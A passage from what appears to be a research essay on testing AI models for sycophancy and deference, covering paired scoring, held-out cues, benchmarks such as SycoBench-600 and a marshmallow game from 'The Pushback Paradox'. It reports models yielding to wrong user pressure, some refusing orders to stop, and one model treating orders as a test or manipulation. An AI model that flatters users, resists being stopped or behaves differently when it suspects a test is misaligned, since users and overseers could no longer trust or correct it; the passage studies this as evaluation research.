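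Scoring whole pairs is stricter than scoring single examples. A model that ignores the report gets half of the examples right but none of the pairs, and a model that guesses gets a quarter of the pairs right. Gardner and colleagues advise writing these tests without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the tests will reflect that model's weaknesses.

The developer should then test with cues, positions and generators that were absent from training. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to say whether a "held-out" test has new questions or new kinds of cue, since the results can be very different. Bias-augmented consistency training made Llama follow the trained hint less often, but barely changed how often it followed five other kinds of hint, such as a planted earlier answer. For the backup scenario, new cues could include an impatient user or a claim that the boss has approved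 the deletion. The report could appear before the request, after it, or in a file the agent has to open. People should write at least some of the test scenes, because generators share many habits.

The last check is to score the model separately on cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong, because a count of changed answers mixes the two. *FIGS* (2026), which compares several sycophancy tests, looked at 40 cases that one test had flagged because the model changed its answer after an objection, and found that nine were valid corrections.

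Even separate rates can mislead if training changes which questions the model answers correctly at first. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure, its accuracy before any user objected fell by 7.1 points on the fact-checking questions and rose by 7.8 points on those about obscure people and places. Its yielding rates before and after training are therefore based on somewhat different questions. Comparing the rates on the same questions avoids this problem.

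How the developer records the decision also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that, on up to a fifth of prompts, a model's first token suggested a different answer from the one it went on to write. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a concern that studies usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has compared with human opinion. With deletions, the developer can avoid both problems by having a program check whether the database still exists.

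The developer should give an untreated copy of the model the same later training on other data to judge whether the improvement survives it. Gupta and colleagues did this with 125 steps of harmless instruction data. Afterwards, the original model and all the trained models followed hints more, so most of the apparent relapse may have been unrelated to the earlier fix.

### Two-sided tests of finished models

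No study seems to have built comply-versus-push-back scenarios and run all of these checks on them. ParanoiaEval comes close with its paired coding tasks, but it doesn't vary the surrounding cues. Two other recent tests measure finished models both on cases where they should comply and on cases where they should push back.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas. The user expressed doubt, appealed to authority or suggested a wrong answer, each in three wordings. The benchmark also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The models differed considerably on both measures, and a model's willingness to change its answer didn't make it selective about which suggestions it accepted.

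The 600 items come from only 272 distinct questions. If a model tends to treat versions of the same question alike, the margin of error on a score near 50% is closer to 6 points, compared with 4 for 600 independent items. A set of deference pairs built from a few scenes would have the same problem.

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would follow an instruction that cost them a reward. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model chooses to take a marshmallow or wait. In the active version, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting until the end earns two, but the user orders the model to take. In the passive version, taking at the start earns 15 and waiting earns three, but the user orders the model to wait. Following the order shows that a user can exploit the model in the active version and stop it in the passive version.

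Each of the 12 models played both versions 20 times. Seven mostly obeyed in both. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini almost always disobeyed in both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every order to take and obeyed every order to wait. In 13 passive games, the twelfth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took in the final round, apparently because it treated the game as already over.

Bühler and colleagues average the two rates of obedience into an index. They also report the rates separately, because a model that can be stopped but not exploited scores 0.5, as would a model that can be exploited but not stopped. Any single score for deference pairs would hide the same difference.

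The game separates obedience from a preference for acting. The backup scenario confuses the two, because complying always means deleting and pushing back always means leaving the database alone. A model could therefore learn from it when to act without learning when to defer. The game doesn't measure whether a model can tell a good instruction from a bad one, since the order was against the model's interest in both versions.

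A developer can fix this by adding scenes in which complying means doing nothing. For example, the user could ask the assistant to skip tonight's backup to save disk space. The assistant should agree if a recent copy already exists and restores properly, and object otherwise.

An artificial test can distort the results, because a model that suspects a trap may push back for that reason. In 11 of the 19 passive games in which Opus 4.6 disobeyed, it called the order a test or an attempt at manipulation. The test scenes should therefore look like ordinary work.

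### Cues nobody thought to vary

No audit can show that a model doesn't rely on cues nobody thought to vary. Writing the scene before choosing the fact protects against unlisted cues in the scene, but not in the reports. An audit also can't reveal a dependence on something that never changes. If every report in the training and test data comes from the same backup program, a model could pass every check and still misread every other program's reports. Gardner and colleagues say much the same about contrast sets, which can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but not that it has learned the right one.

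Rare mistakes are hard to rule out, even for the cues that a test covers. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example, deleting a production database was worthwhile only if the chance of having no usable backup was below 0.05%. To show that a model meets that standard, a developer would need about 6,000 test deletions without a mistake, in scenes like those the model will meet in use.
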